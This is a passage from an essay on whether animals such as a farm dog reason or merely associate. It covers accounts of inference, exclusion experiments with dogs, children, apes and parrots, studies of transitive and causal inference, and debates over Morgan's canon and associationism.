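It is hard to say what the taking is. Suppose the farmhand believes (A) that the cows are due if the sun is setting, and (B) that the sun is setting. If taking is a further belief, he also needs to believe (C) that A and B support the conclusion that the cows are due. But then he is reasoning from A, B and C, so he must also believe (D) that these three support the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll set out this regress in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), in which the Tortoise accepts each premise Achilles adds but never accepts the conclusion.

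Boghossian later suggested that the taking is an intuition, in which the conclusion simply seems to follow. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, reports Eric Marcus's objection that if an inference needs an attitude to support it, that attitude seems to need support too, whether it is a belief or an intuition. Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people gain by inference and that an account of inference can do without it, but does not think the condition incoherent.

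If we drop the requirement that a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion, we need another way to explain the difference between drawing a conclusion and merely having one turn up. People do sometimes take premises to support a conclusion, as when they check a proof. The regress shows only that such a check can't be a further step that every inference needs before it can begin.

The cow dog would probably not qualify. Boghossian denies that taking requires thoughts about one's own thoughts, so he doesn't rule animals out by definition. But he is concerned with reasoners who are aware, or can become aware, of why they move from some beliefs to others, and nothing the dog does at dusk suggests that kind of awareness.

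### Following a built-in rule

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, start from something less demanding, which they call a *bare inferential transition*. A step from one mental state to another is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

- Both states have parts in a definite arrangement, as a sentence does and a picture does not.
- A rule built into the mind's architecture covers the step because of how those parts are arranged.
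- Nothing else comes in between to cause the step.

The rule might be the one that leads from "if this, then that" and "this" to "that". It works the same way for sunsets and cows as for whistling kettles and hot water. But the association between salt and pepper connects only those two ideas and doesn't depend on how a thought is put together.

This stops the regress, because the rule acts on the premises and is never one of them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a mind guided by such a rule already implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion. They call the step a rich inferential transition when the thinker is also disposed to endorse it. The rule need not be a good one. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) point out that a mind could have a built-in rule for reasoning backwards, from "if the sun is setting, the cows are due" and "the cows are due"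 to "the sun is setting". Such a mind would reason badly, but it would still be making inferences.

The cow dog could qualify without any awareness of its reasons, but only if its thoughts have the right structure. If it finds the cows with something like a mental map, it makes no bare inferential transition, however well it uses the map. A dog that applied one pattern to cows, goats and the children's school bus would give some evidence of a general rule, though not conclusive evidence. The account is very hard to test by watching an animal, because it allows a mind to have a rule but seldom follow it because of errors, or to behave regularly as if it had a rule that it lacks. The account also doesn't solve the problem of the pocket calculator, which follows rules of form but doesn't seem to have a reason for its answer.

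### Judging by similarity

Cameron Buckner (2019) thinks accounts like these leave out animals and infants that do reason. As Gottlieb and colleagues describe his view, an animal makes the simplest kind of inference when it compares its present situation with ones it has met before and judges that the present one belongs to a category. He regards inference as a refined form of association, so he sees no sharp line between the two.

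His example is a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, whose kicks can be deadly. These lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them, and they attack it there. The sight of a giraffe is ambiguous, since it means danger in one place and food in another, and a lioness has to judge which situation she is in. Gottlieb and colleagues add a case in which she judges wrongly, because a storm has left a layer of sand that looks deep enough to trap the giraffe but isn't. She has still judged the situation by its similarity to earlier ones, so she has made an inference, though a bad one.

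James also thought that similar cases help a reasoner notice the right attribute, as they do for the lioness, but he thought animals could hardly use this method. On Buckner's view, the cow dog could qualify fairly easily. It might be enough for the dog to stay at home under a black sky at noon because the scene was more like past storms than past sunsets.

This standard may be too easy to meet, since Wundt's poodle also relied on similarity when it shut new doors. Buckner needs a way to distinguish the lioness's judgement from the ordinary spread of a learned response to similar things. Her flexibility may provide one, because she treats the same animal differently in different places. But a rat can learn to press a lever only when a light is on, and few people would call that reasoning. Similarity also wouldn't prepare the cow dog for the goats on their first evening.

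### Taking without reflection

Melis tries to keep the taking condition and still make room for animals, starting with what an observer could look for. In one example, Sam believes that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams were playing each other, so the premise supports the conclusion. But Sam dislikes Real Madrid so much that almost any belief would have led to the same conclusion, and it is only an accident that this one was a good reason. Melis argues that someone making a real inference would rely on the premises only if they gave reasonable support, and would give up the conclusion after finding that a premise was wrong, unless there was some other reason to keep it.

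He then suggests that the thinker experiences this as a feeling that the step is right or wrong. His evidence includes a task in which people or animals choose one symbol for a dense pattern of dots and another for a sparse one. A correct choice earns a reward, and a mistake brings a pause in which they can't earn any. A third symbol lets them skip to the next pattern without penalty, and they choose it mainly when the pattern is borderline. Melis thinks a feeling of uncertainty guides them, without any thought about their own minds. Drawing a conclusion might work in a similar way. Because the feeling is not a belief or intuition that the premises support the conclusion, it needs no further attitude to back it up, and the regress doesn't start.

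The feeling has weaknesses as a guide, some of which Melis acknowledges. Research by Valerie Thompson and colleagues suggests that people's feelings of rightness depend more on how plausible a conclusion is than on whether it follows. Melis also thinks the feeling comes partly from how smoothly a step goes, and habit makes steps go smoothly. The cow dog's run to the pasture might feel right after a thousand evenings even if the dog had never inferred anything. To separate inference from habit, Melis must therefore rely mainly on the other half of his account, the willingness to give up a conclusion when its support fails. The farmer could test the cow dog for this. If the dog usually goes out at dusk but stays at home after watching the whole herd come in, and goes out after watching only half of it, its behaviour depends on whether cows are still in the pasture. The farmer would then have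 fair grounds for crediting it with unreflective taking.

### How the accounts differ over the same dog

If a dog watches the farmer move the herd in the morning and heads straight for the new field at dusk, Melis and Buckner could both accept this as inference, given enough similar results. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would need to know whether the dog's thoughts have a structure that a rule can act on. Boghossian would need some sign that the dog could become aware of its reasons. Better experiments might reveal more about how the dog stores what it saw, but they could not settle how much awareness inference requires.

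| Account | What makes a step an inference | Could the cow dog qualify? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | It goes through a feature that the reasoner has picked out | Yes, if it copes with new cases by using the right feature | A single success may be luck or confusion |
| Boghossian | The thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason | Probably not | If taking is another belief, it leads to a regress |
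| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | A built-in rule acts on the structure of the thoughts | Only if its thoughts are built somewhat like sentences | Behaviour may not reveal the rule |
| Buckner | The animal judges the situation by its similarity to earlier ones | Yes, fairly easily | It is hard to separate from an ordinary learned response |
| Melis | The conclusion depends on its support, and the step feels right | Yes, if it changes course when the support fails | Habits can feel right too |

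## Can experiments on animals separate inference from association?

The farmer's tests of the cow dog are imaginary, but psychologists have run real tests on dogs, apes, parrots, pigeons and rats. Many of these tests are versions of the problem in an ancient story about a dog at a junction.

### Chrysippus' dog

Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, described a dog that tracks its quarry to a place where three paths meet. The dog sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Chrysippus's own account has not survived. Aberdein's *Logic for Dogs* quotes the version of Sextus Empiricus, a later sceptic, in which the dog "in effect reasons" that the quarry went one of three ways, did not take the first or the second, and therefore took the third. This is a *disjunctive syllogism*: P or Q, not P, therefore Q. Chrysippus may have meant that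 the dog really followed this argument, or only that a natural ability can pass for reason.

The story suggests inference only because the dog takes the third path without sniffing it. If it had sniffed all three paths and followed the one with the scent, smell alone would explain its choice.

In March 1615, scholars at Cambridge debated before King James I whether dogs could make syllogisms. John Preston argued that a hound thinks the hare went this way or that way, smells that it did not go this way, and acts on the conclusion that it went that way. Matthew Wren replied that the hound relied on smell alone. The poet Coleridge later explained how a dog could smell the scent on the last road without going to sniff it, since a breeze might carry the scent to the junction. The king sided with Preston and offered an example of a reasoning dog from his own experience.

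Aberdein thinks Wren's reply misses the point, because discrediting one story about one dog doesn't settle what dogs can do. That's fair, but an experimenter still has to answer Wren first by ruling out smell, because an animal that can smell the reward doesn't need to work out where it is.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla (not the Robert Rescorla of the learning rule) has proposed another reading. As Melis summarises it, an animal can succeed by updating something like a map according to the rules of probability. Suppose the dog starts by giving each path a probability of one third, and that it detects a trail nine times out of ten when there is one. If it finds nothing on the first path, the probability of that path drops to about 0.05 and the other two rise to about 0.48 each. If it then finds nothing on the second, the third rises to 0.83. That might well be enough for the dog to take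 the third path without sniffing it. The dog would only have updated the probabilities on its map, which requires no thought of the form "P or Q".

### Speeding up or slowing down

Watson, Gergely and colleagues (2001), in *Distinguishing logic from association in the solution of an invisible displacement task*, turned the story into an experiment with three screens. They tested 19 dogs and 24 children aged four to six, none of whom had done the task before. An adult showed a toy, put it in a container, and crouched behind each screen in turn. Then the adult came back and showed that the container was empty.

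A searcher who is sure that a toy is behind one of three screens should grow more confident after each empty screen that the next one hides it. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after one empty screen and to 1 after two, so the searcher should hurry to the last screen. If an animal merely associates the screens with the toy, each empty screen is an extinction trial, which weakens the association. With the learning rate of 0.3 from the earlier example and a starting strength of 1, the association falls to 0.70 after one empty screen and 0.49 after two, so the animal should slow down.

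The adult had pocketed the toy while crouching, so there was no toy to smell behind any of the screens. After finding nothing behind the first two screens, the children tended to check the third faster, while the dogs were significantly slower to check it.

This is a much better test than watching a dog at a junction, because the two explanations predicted opposite results. The children sped up, as exclusion predicts, which shows that the task could produce that effect. The result also counts against Michael Rescorla's account as applied to these dogs, because a dog that shifted probabilities around a mental map should have sped up too.

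Tsiourti (2023) points out a flaw in this measure in *Food vs. Toy*. The original speed score combined the time spent running between screens with the time spent looking behind them, so a dog that lingered at the later screens because it was more confident of finding the toy would have counted as slow. She repeated the test with 43 dogs and then with another 45, measuring running and looking separately and using video tracking to work out how far each dog had run. In both experiments the dogs again slowed down between screens, by roughly 17 per cent for each further screen on her fitted estimates. The time they spent looking behind the screens did not change reliably. It made no difference whether they were searching for a favourite toy or for food.

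Tsiourti concludes that dogs rely mainly on association in this task. Her results make it hard to dismiss the dogs' slowing on later runs as an accident of measurement, but its cause is less certain. The first run began with the owner's command and went from the owner to a screen, whereas later runs began behind a screen where the dog had been searching. Dogs might run more slowly on later runs whatever they expected to find. The children in the original study sped up despite facing the same layout, but Tsiourti tested no children. Nearly half of her dogs also took indirect routes, such as going back to a screen they had already searched or visiting their owners on the way.

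A dog might also doubt that the toy is behind any of the screens. The toy had stayed in the container in half of the original practice trials, and in the real test this doubt would have been correct. The dog might, for example, think there is a 30 per cent chance that the toy is somewhere else.

| | Before the first screen | Before the second | Before the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative strength, weakened by extinction | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
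| Chance that the next screen hides the toy, with no doubt | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Chance that the next screen hides the toy, with 30 per cent doubt | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Chance that any remaining screen hides it, with 30 per cent doubt | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

A dog that is unsure whether the toy is behind any of the screens still grows more confident about the next screen each time it finds one empty. But its expectation of finding the toy behind any screen falls, though less steeply than the association does. If that expectation sets its speed, the dog will slow down even if it reasons by exclusion. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that dogs are sure of the premises and run faster the surer they are of the next screen, but weaker evidence against reasoning by exclusion in general.

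### Two cups, then four

Dogs do better in a simpler task with two cups. An experimenter hides a reward in one cup, shows the animal that the other is empty, and lets it choose. According to Tsiourti, dogs chose the cup with the reward if the experimenter touched and looked at both cups but showed the inside of only one. When another team shook the empty cup to let dogs hear that it was empty, the dogs chose correctly on fewer than 40 per cent of trials, perhaps because the shaking drew them to the wrong cup.

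Great apes often pass the visual version. Melis discusses a study by Engelmann and colleagues (2023) in which chimpanzees chose the right cup on 95 per cent of trials. Children pass before they can say much about what they are doing. *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy* (Feiman, Mody and Carey, 2022) reports that infants failed at 15 months but succeeded robustly by 20 months.

However, an animal could easily pass this test without a disjunctive syllogism. It could simply avoid the cup it has seen to be empty. This explanation has lost favour because some animals also succeed in versions where they never see an empty cup. Another possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that the animal never represents "one or the other". As Cognition and Culture's *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?* explains, a toddler may think of each cup separately as a place where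 the ball might be. When one turns out to be empty, the toddler looks in the other because the ball might still be there, but is no surer of finding it than before. An animal might also guess that the reward is in one cup and, on seeing that it isn't, guess the other.

Mody and Carey (2016) designed a four-cup task to separate these possibilities. *When can young children reason about an exclusive disjunction?* (Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw, 2020) describes two pairs of cups, with one sticker hidden in each pair. The experimenter shows that one cup is empty, and the child may then choose one cup. The empty cup's partner must contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance of containing one.

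| What the child does | Correct choices with two cups | Correct choices with four cups |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the empty cup and picks any other | All | 1/3 |
| Guesses one place for each sticker, and replaces a guess that proves wrong | All | 1/2 |
| Works out that the partner must hold a sticker | All | Nearly all |
| Always picks the cup beside the one just shown | All | All |

Every strategy leads to the same choice when there are two cups, but with four, only the last two strategies score clearly above one half. A score above one third rules out mere avoidance of the empty cup, but a child who holds one guess for each pair will also beat one third, so a convincing result has to beat one half.

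In Mody and Carey's experiment, children aged three to five preferred the partner cup, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not. Even younger toddlers pass with two cups, so passing that test evidently doesn't guarantee passing with four. The two-and-a-half-year-olds may have lacked the idea that one cup or the other must hold the sticker. They may also have had trouble keeping track of two stickers and four cups.

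Some animals have passed the harder test, which uses four cups. Pepperberg and colleagues (2019) reported that Griffin, a grey parrot with long experience of laboratory tasks, succeeded. Ferrigno and colleagues (2021) reported that monkeys also favoured the partner of the empty cup over the cups in the other pair. Merely avoiding empty cups would not explain either result.

The last row of the table remains a problem. The cup beside the empty one always holds a sticker, while each cup in the other pair holds one only half the time. Over many trials, an animal could learn from the rewards to choose the cup beside the empty one. The first few choices are therefore more informative than the average, because the animal has had little chance to learn this rule. Another check is to remove a sticker from one cup in full view of the animal. The other cup in that pair must then be empty, so an animal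 that has learned to choose the neighbouring cup will choose wrongly, while one that understands the arrangement will choose from the other pair.

Failure is also hard to interpret. Engelmann and colleagues gave their chimpanzees a task with three cups, in which one piece of apple was certainly in cup A and another was in either B or C. The chimpanzees chose A on only 51 per cent of trials, which the researchers took as a reason to doubt that they had used logic with two cups. An animal that guessed one location for each piece of apple would be choosing between A and one other cup, so guessing would produce a similar figure. But Melis objects that nothing in this task lets the animal eliminate a cup. It has to judge probability by comparing a certain reward with two uncertain ones, and apes are known to find such comparisons difficult. He adds that people with little training in logic would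 do badly on a university logic quiz, but this wouldn't show that they can't draw simple deductions. The chimpanzees' 51 per cent is therefore weak evidence about how they managed 95 per cent with two cups.

### Ordering a list or adding up its rewards

Association might also explain evidence for *transitive inference*, such as inferring that A is before C because A is before B and B is before C. In the experiment that Allen criticised, an animal learns to pick the earlier letter in each of the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE, and then has to choose between B and D. Pigeons trained this way tend to choose B. Blaisdell reports that researchers disagree about whether animals make such choices because they represent the order or because of *value transfer*, in which an item gains value by appearing alongside a more valuable one.

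The choice between B and D can't settle this, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose an item's direct value is the share of its training pairs in which choosing it is rewarded. A then has a value of 1, while B, C and D each have 0.5 and E has 0. Now suppose the unrewarded item in each pair gains one fifth of its partner's total value.

| Item | Direct value | Gain from its partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
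| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| E | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The totals follow the order of the list, although no step in the calculation represents an order. A pigeon that always picked the more valuable item would choose B over D and appear to have made a transitive inference.

Value transfer needs evidence beyond the result it was meant to explain, so Zentall and Sherburne (1994) tested for it separately. They trained pigeons on two pairs of items, each containing one item that was never rewarded. The other item was always rewarded in one pair and rewarded half the time in the other. When given a choice between the two unrewarded items, the pigeons preferred the one whose partner had always been rewarded. The items had no order to infer, so value does seem to spread between them as the explanation requires.

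That doesn't prove that value transfer produces the choice of B over D. Their values in the table differ by only 0.07, and a different assumption about how much value spreads would change that difference. Jensen and colleagues (2019) ran a stronger test, which set value against order. They gave monkeys larger rewards for items later in a list, but rewarded them only for choosing the earlier item of each pair. The monkeys made more mistakes when the rewards favoured the later items, so value affected their choices. But they eventually learned to choose the earlier items, which they could not have done by following reward size alone. This doesn't settle what pigeons do, since they may rely on value much more heavily than monkeys.

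### Did the rat know it had caused the tone?

A farmhand who finds the yard wet may conclude that it has rained and that the hay outside is wet too. If he has just hosed down the yard himself, the yard is just as wet, but that isn't evidence of rain, so he has no reason to worry about the hay.

Blaisdell and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats distinguish between observing an event and causing it. The rats were first shown a light that was followed sometimes by a tone and at other times by food. If they understood that the light caused both, they should infer from the tone that the light had come on and that food was coming. In the test, some rats simply heard the tone, while others heard it whenever they pressed a new lever. Blaisdell argues that a rat relying on association should expect food in either case, because it associates the tone with the light and the light with food, but that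 a rat that knew it had produced the tone itself should not. The rats that only heard the tone looked in the feeder more often than those that produced it with the lever.

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) argued that association was sufficient to explain the results. A rat can't press or investigate a lever while its head is in the feeder, and this *response competition* could make one group visit the feeder less even if both groups expected food equally.

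The original experiment had a partial check on this. The rats had also learned that a noise was followed directly by food. When they produced the noise with the lever, they looked in the feeder about as often as rats that merely heard it. This fits the causal account, because the noise leads to food whoever produces it. If pressing the lever always kept rats from the feeder, it should have done so here too. But competition could still explain the difference between the noise and the tone if a strong expectation of food pulls a rat away from the lever and a weak one doesn't. The noise had come right before food, whereas the tone was connected to food only through the light.

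Blaisdell cites several later experiments, all by him and his collaborators, that had the same outcome. These replications make it more likely that the effect is real, but they can't distinguish causal reasoning from response competition unless they also vary how much the lever interferes with the response being measured.

Blaisdell regards an experiment by Polack and colleagues (2013) as perhaps the best direct evidence that an animal can learn a causal relation. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for water, and then learned that pressing it also produced a tone. With the lever gone, some of them learned that a shock followed the tone. When the lever returned, these rats pressed it much less than rats for which the tone and shock had not been paired. Blaisdell argues that a mere association between tone and shock would give them no reason to avoid the lever, since a tone can signal a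 shock without causing it. But a chain of associations could produce the same behaviour. The lever reminds the rat of the tone, the tone reminds it of the shock, and the frightened rat stops pressing. The rats may have understood that pressing would cause a shock, but they could have behaved this way without understanding that.

### Fixing the predictions before the test

The rat dispute shows why it matters whether a prediction is made before or after an experiment. Before the experiment, association appeared to predict equal interest in the feeder. Afterwards, the associative account could also explain the unequal interest by appealing to response competition. Adding this explanation later is legitimate, because rats do have to leave a lever to reach a feeder, but it becomes useful evidence only if it then predicts something that the causal account does not. For example, the experimenter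 could withdraw the lever into the wall as soon as the rat pressed it. The rats should then look for food if the lever had been keeping them from the feeder, but they should still stay away if they had discounted the tone because they caused it.

Researchers also have to specify in their predictions how an expectation turns into behaviour. For the dogs and screens, they would have to decide beforehand whether speed reflects confidence that the toy is behind the next screen or hope of finding it at all. Otherwise, someone who favours reasoning as the explanation could attribute the dogs' slowing to doubt, but could just as easily have attributed speeding up to certainty.

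The screen experiment would better separate inference from association if the adult visited all three screens on some trials and only two on others, still pocketing the toy each time. The experimenter would compare how fast the dogs run to the second screen after finding nothing behind the first, using the same pair of screens in both kinds of trial. A dog that reasons by exclusion and is sure of its premises should expect the toy behind the second screen with probability 1/2 if the adult visited three screens, and with certainty if the adult visited two. It should therefore run faster when the adult visited two. A dog whose association is weakening has found one empty screen in both cases, so it should run at the same speed.

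## If association explains the behaviour, does that rule out reasoning?

Suppose the farmer has tried every test he can think of, and association can account for everything the cow dog does. That rules out reasoning only if a dog guided by association can't also be reasoning.

The answer depends partly on what "reasoning" means. Morgan wrote in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* that animals plainly reason if the word means using past experience to deal with somewhat varying circumstances. He reserved the word for a more demanding ability, attending to relations themselves, which he thought people credited to animals far too easily.

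### Morgan's canon

Morgan's remedy was his canon, the rule that nobody should interpret an action as the work of a higher mental faculty if they can interpret it as the work of a lower one. By "higher" he meant further along in the evolution and development of the mind. Under this rule, if his terrier could have learned to open the gate by trial and error, we shouldn't conclude that it understood how the latch worked.

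Morgan defended this rule while admitting that the simplest explanation of a clever dog's behaviour may be that it thinks as we do. He answered that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". For example, a sudden crack in the earth's crust would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado's canyon than a river wearing away rock for ages, but geologists accept that the river formed it. Psychologists often defend the rule as a preference for simple explanations, which was not Morgan's reason for it.

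Morgan's grounds were evolutionary. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, he considered three ways in which a dog's mind might differ from a person's. It might be close to ours in the lower faculties and lack the highest. It might have all our faculties, each reduced in the same proportion. Or each faculty might vary separately, so that a dog could surpass us in one, fall short in another and lack a third altogether. Morgan thought the third was most likely, because natural selection develops whatever helps a species in its own way of life. An animal may therefore lack any particular higher faculty, and anyone who credits it with one has to show that it is there.

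If faculties vary separately, that is a good reason not to assume that dogs reason. It doesn't justify assuming that they don't, because a dog might be weak in the lower faculty that supposedly explains its behaviour.

Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, find a better argument in Morgan's work. It assumes that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty is already sufficient, the higher one would bring no new advantage, so it wouldn't have evolved. Morgan applied this argument to his terrier because he could see no practical use for the dog in perceiving relations.

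Clatterbuck and Sober aim to reconstruct the argument without defending it, and it has a gap. The argument holds only if the lower faculty can do every job in the animal's life, but an experimenter usually tests only one. A dog might handle sticks well by trial and error and still benefit from understanding relations when it hunts.

People often forget Morgan's addition that the canon doesn't rule out explaining a particular act by a higher process if we already have independent evidence that the animal uses that process. We know that farmhands reason, so the canon doesn't justify denying that a farmhand reasoned about the cows merely because habit would also have sent him out.

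### Why should the lower process win?

When a lower or a higher faculty could explain what an animal did, Morgan's canon might require us to accept the lower explanation, or only not to accept the higher one. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, finds both uses in Morgan's writing. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, though, Morgan meant that we should deny the higher faculty, not just withhold judgment about it.

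Denying that the dog reasons is hard to justify from its behaviour alone. Suppose the farmer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the dog reasons about the cows, and that it is 90 per cent likely to set out at dusk under either explanation. After he watches it set out, the chance that it reasons is 0.2 × 0.9 divided by (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is still 20 per cent. An observation that is equally likely under both explanations isn't evidence for one over the other, so a preference for association needs other grounds.

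Fitzpatrick uses the term "armchair denialism" for rejecting a higher process because someone has thought of a lower one that could explain the behaviour. His example is Peter Carruthers's treatment of experiments like the one in which animals can skip a difficult pattern of dots. Carruthers argued that the animals could do this without thinking about their own minds, and that we should therefore refuse, at least for now, to credit them with such thoughts. Fitzpatrick would leave the question open until the evidence favoured one side.

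Explanations can be simple in different ways, so an appeal to simplicity doesn't settle the matter. An associative explanation may need more assumptions about the animal's past. James's account of the sledge dogs, for instance, relied on a history of cracking ice and getting wet that he had to supply himself.

Elliott Sober has pointed out that evolutionary history can also favour explaining behaviour by the higher process. Suppose people and chimpanzees both solve some problem, and people do it by reasoning. If both species inherited that ability from a common ancestor, it evolved only once. If each species has its own mechanism, two mechanisms had to evolve. This argument is weaker when the alternative is association. The common ancestor could presumably already learn by association, so chimpanzees could have kept that mechanism while the human line added reasoning, which also takes only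 one change. Sober's point favours shared reasoning only if ordinary associative learning couldn't produce what the chimpanzees do.

A defender of the canon can reply that lower processes are more common. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, associative learning occurs in nearly all vertebrates and in some invertebrates, such as honeybees and cuttlefish. If we know that a species learns this way, it makes sense to rule out association before crediting the animal with something rarer. Fitzpatrick accepts that background knowledge can make a lower explanation more likely, and doubts that a fruit fly's tiny brain could support thoughts about its own thinking. But that reason is specific to flies, and doesn't justify preferring lower explanations for chimpanzees, which are closely related to humans, who certainly do have such thoughts.

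Preferring less demanding explanations also has drawbacks. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. A less demanding explanation was available at the time, that the bees followed the scent on returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have discovered the dance language if he had accepted that explanation.

Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with *evidentialism*, under which we should endorse an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether they are higher or lower. Morgan sometimes worked this way himself. *Building a Science of Animal Minds* (Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, 2017) describes how he had accepted an earlier naturalist's view that newly hatched chicks peck accurately by instinct. He then raised chicks in an incubator, away from adult birds. They pecked at things straight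 away but handled food clumsily, and they had to taste bad caterpillars before they avoided them. Morgan concluded that learning guided the pecking, which moved the chicks up his own scale from instinct to intelligence.

He was just as willing to criticise claims that animals cannot reason. In 1898 he objected that shutting a starving kitten in one of Thorndike's boxes was more likely to make it hiss than act rationally. He still saw no evidence of reasoning in Thorndike's curves, but he did not think the experiments had ruled it out.

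### What the word "associative" leaves open

Even when the evidence favours an associative explanation, the kind of process involved may be unclear. In *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, Buckner says the standard practice in comparative psychology is to accept a cognitive explanation only after painstakingly ruling out associative ones. He argues that researchers are increasingly unsure how to apply the distinction because some recent models seem to meet the criteria for both association and cognition.

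A reflex triggered by dusk and an expectation the cow dog uses to choose a route can both count as associative. Suppose the dog learned by association where the cows graze, then used that knowledge to compare two routes it had never taken. Calling its behaviour associative would explain how the dog got the knowledge, but not how the dog used it.

In *Rethinking Associations in Psychology* (2016), the philosopher Mike Dacey makes the more general claim that calling two thoughts associated means only that one tends to bring on the other. It doesn't specify the mechanism, and different mechanisms could produce this tendency. If he is right, "association" is a placeholder in an incomplete explanation, and it can't compete with reasoning until someone supplies the mechanism.

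That may go too far, because associationists did make claims about the mechanism, for example that a link changes only through further experience and not through argument. Maguire proposes using the word "association" only for accounts in which one state brings on another, though not necessarily the reverse, and the link both arises from regularities in the animal's experience and tracks them. This would stop researchers from defending an associative explanation by adding whatever they needed to the model, but a link of this kind might still be part of a larger process that counts as reasoning.

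Comparative psychologists may also care less about the contrast between association and cognition than their critics suppose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that respondents to a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, by Voudouris and colleagues, did not appear to think that Morgan's canon distinguishes the two.

### How associations can carry out an inference

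A process can have more than one correct description. A computer adding up a bill is also a set of circuits switching on and off. These descriptions are compatible because the computer adds by switching its circuits.

A network of weighted connections can work the same way. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). Each connection has a weight of −1, and the unit switches on if the weighted total is above −1.5.

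| First input | Second input | Weighted total | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | On |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | On |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | On |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | Off |

A unit with two weighted inputs can be set up to be off only when both inputs are on. Engineers call a circuit that behaves this way a NAND gate, and with enough of them they can build all the logic circuits in a computer. A network made only of weighted connections could therefore follow a rule of inference, or work out that fifty minutes after 8.40 is 9.30.

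Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticised network theories of mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), arguing that links between ideas couldn't explain why anyone who can think that the dog is chasing the cow can also think that the cow is chasing the dog. Both thoughts contain the same ideas, so the difference lies in how the ideas fit together. But Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might carry out a process that is sensitive to this structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many, perhaps most, philosophers who think the mind works like a classical computer also think that the brain is an associative network.

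Paul Smolensky, a supporter of networks, argued in reply that rules might describe a network's behaviour only approximately, as Newton's laws approximate a more exact physics. In that case the network wouldn't be running a program of rules, even if it usually behaved as though it were. So we have to find out whether a particular network carries out an inference, and can't assume that it does just because some network could.

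The simplicity of a system's parts doesn't show that the system isn't reasoning. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner named the *redescription fallacy*, which is arguing that a system can't have some mental capacity merely because a less flattering description of its workings is also true. They compare it to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. That conclusion would need a further argument that hammers and strings can't produce harmony.

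The fallacy is common in discussions of language models, but it is just as easy to commit with a dog. A dog's neurons are only passing on signals whether or not it reasons, and so are the farmer's, so this fact is not evidence against reasoning. But if the dog goes out whenever the light fades, even after it has seen the cows come in, that is evidence that it isn't reasoning about the cows, because a dog that was would probably not do this.

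### People learn by association too

If association ruled out reasoning, it might rule out much human reasoning too. David Hume compared human and animal reasoning in *A Treatise of Human Nature* and *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). One of his examples is an old greyhound that leaves the tiring part of the chase to younger dogs and places itself where it can meet the hare as she doubles back. The hound relies on its experience of hares. Hume thought that custom, the habit that repeated experience produces, leads it to expect the hare there. He thought it couldn't be relying on an argument that the future will resemble the past, because that would be far too difficult for a dog.

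Hume said the same of children, most adults, and philosophers in ordinary life. A farmhand who hears thunder brings in the washing without first proving that nature is uniform. Hume also proposed a test for theories of the mind. If people and animals do the same thing, an explanation too sophisticated for animals is probably wrong about people too.

We could conclude from this argument that the hound reasons, as people do, or that most people are not reasoning either when they expect rain after thunder. Hume said something close to each. In the *Treatise* he found it obvious that animals have reason, but called reason itself "a wonderful and unintelligible instinct in our souls". In the *Enquiry* he said that neither animals nor most people are guided by reasoning when they draw such conclusions.

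The comparison also doesn't cover everything people do. Hume thought that mathematical proof was different from custom, and he gave rules for working out which of several circumstances had caused an effect. The passenger explained the smoking stove by the flow of air, which the brakeman could not have done from habit alone. Still, Hume's argument does show that we can't dismiss the greyhound's expectation because it depends on custom while accepting the farmhand's without question.

 

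Hume explained much apparent reasoning as habit. *The Propositional Nature of Human Associative Learning* (2009), by Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond, argues the reverse, explaining apparent habit as reasoning. In their view, a person sweats at a tone that comes before a shock because they have come to believe that the tone signals a shock. Telling people that a shock will follow the tone can also make them sweat at it, even if the two have never been paired.

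Blocking provides another argument that people reason. Suppose people learn that one food causes an allergic reaction, and then see the same reaction after that food and a new one together. They tend to judge the new food harmless, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts. But if the reaction was already as strong as it could be, the new food might be harmful without making any visible difference. Experiments have found weaker blocking in this case. The rule doesn't predict this, because the first food already leads people to expect the whole reaction, whether or not it is at its maximum. But someone weighing the evidence should take into account whether a stronger reaction was possible.

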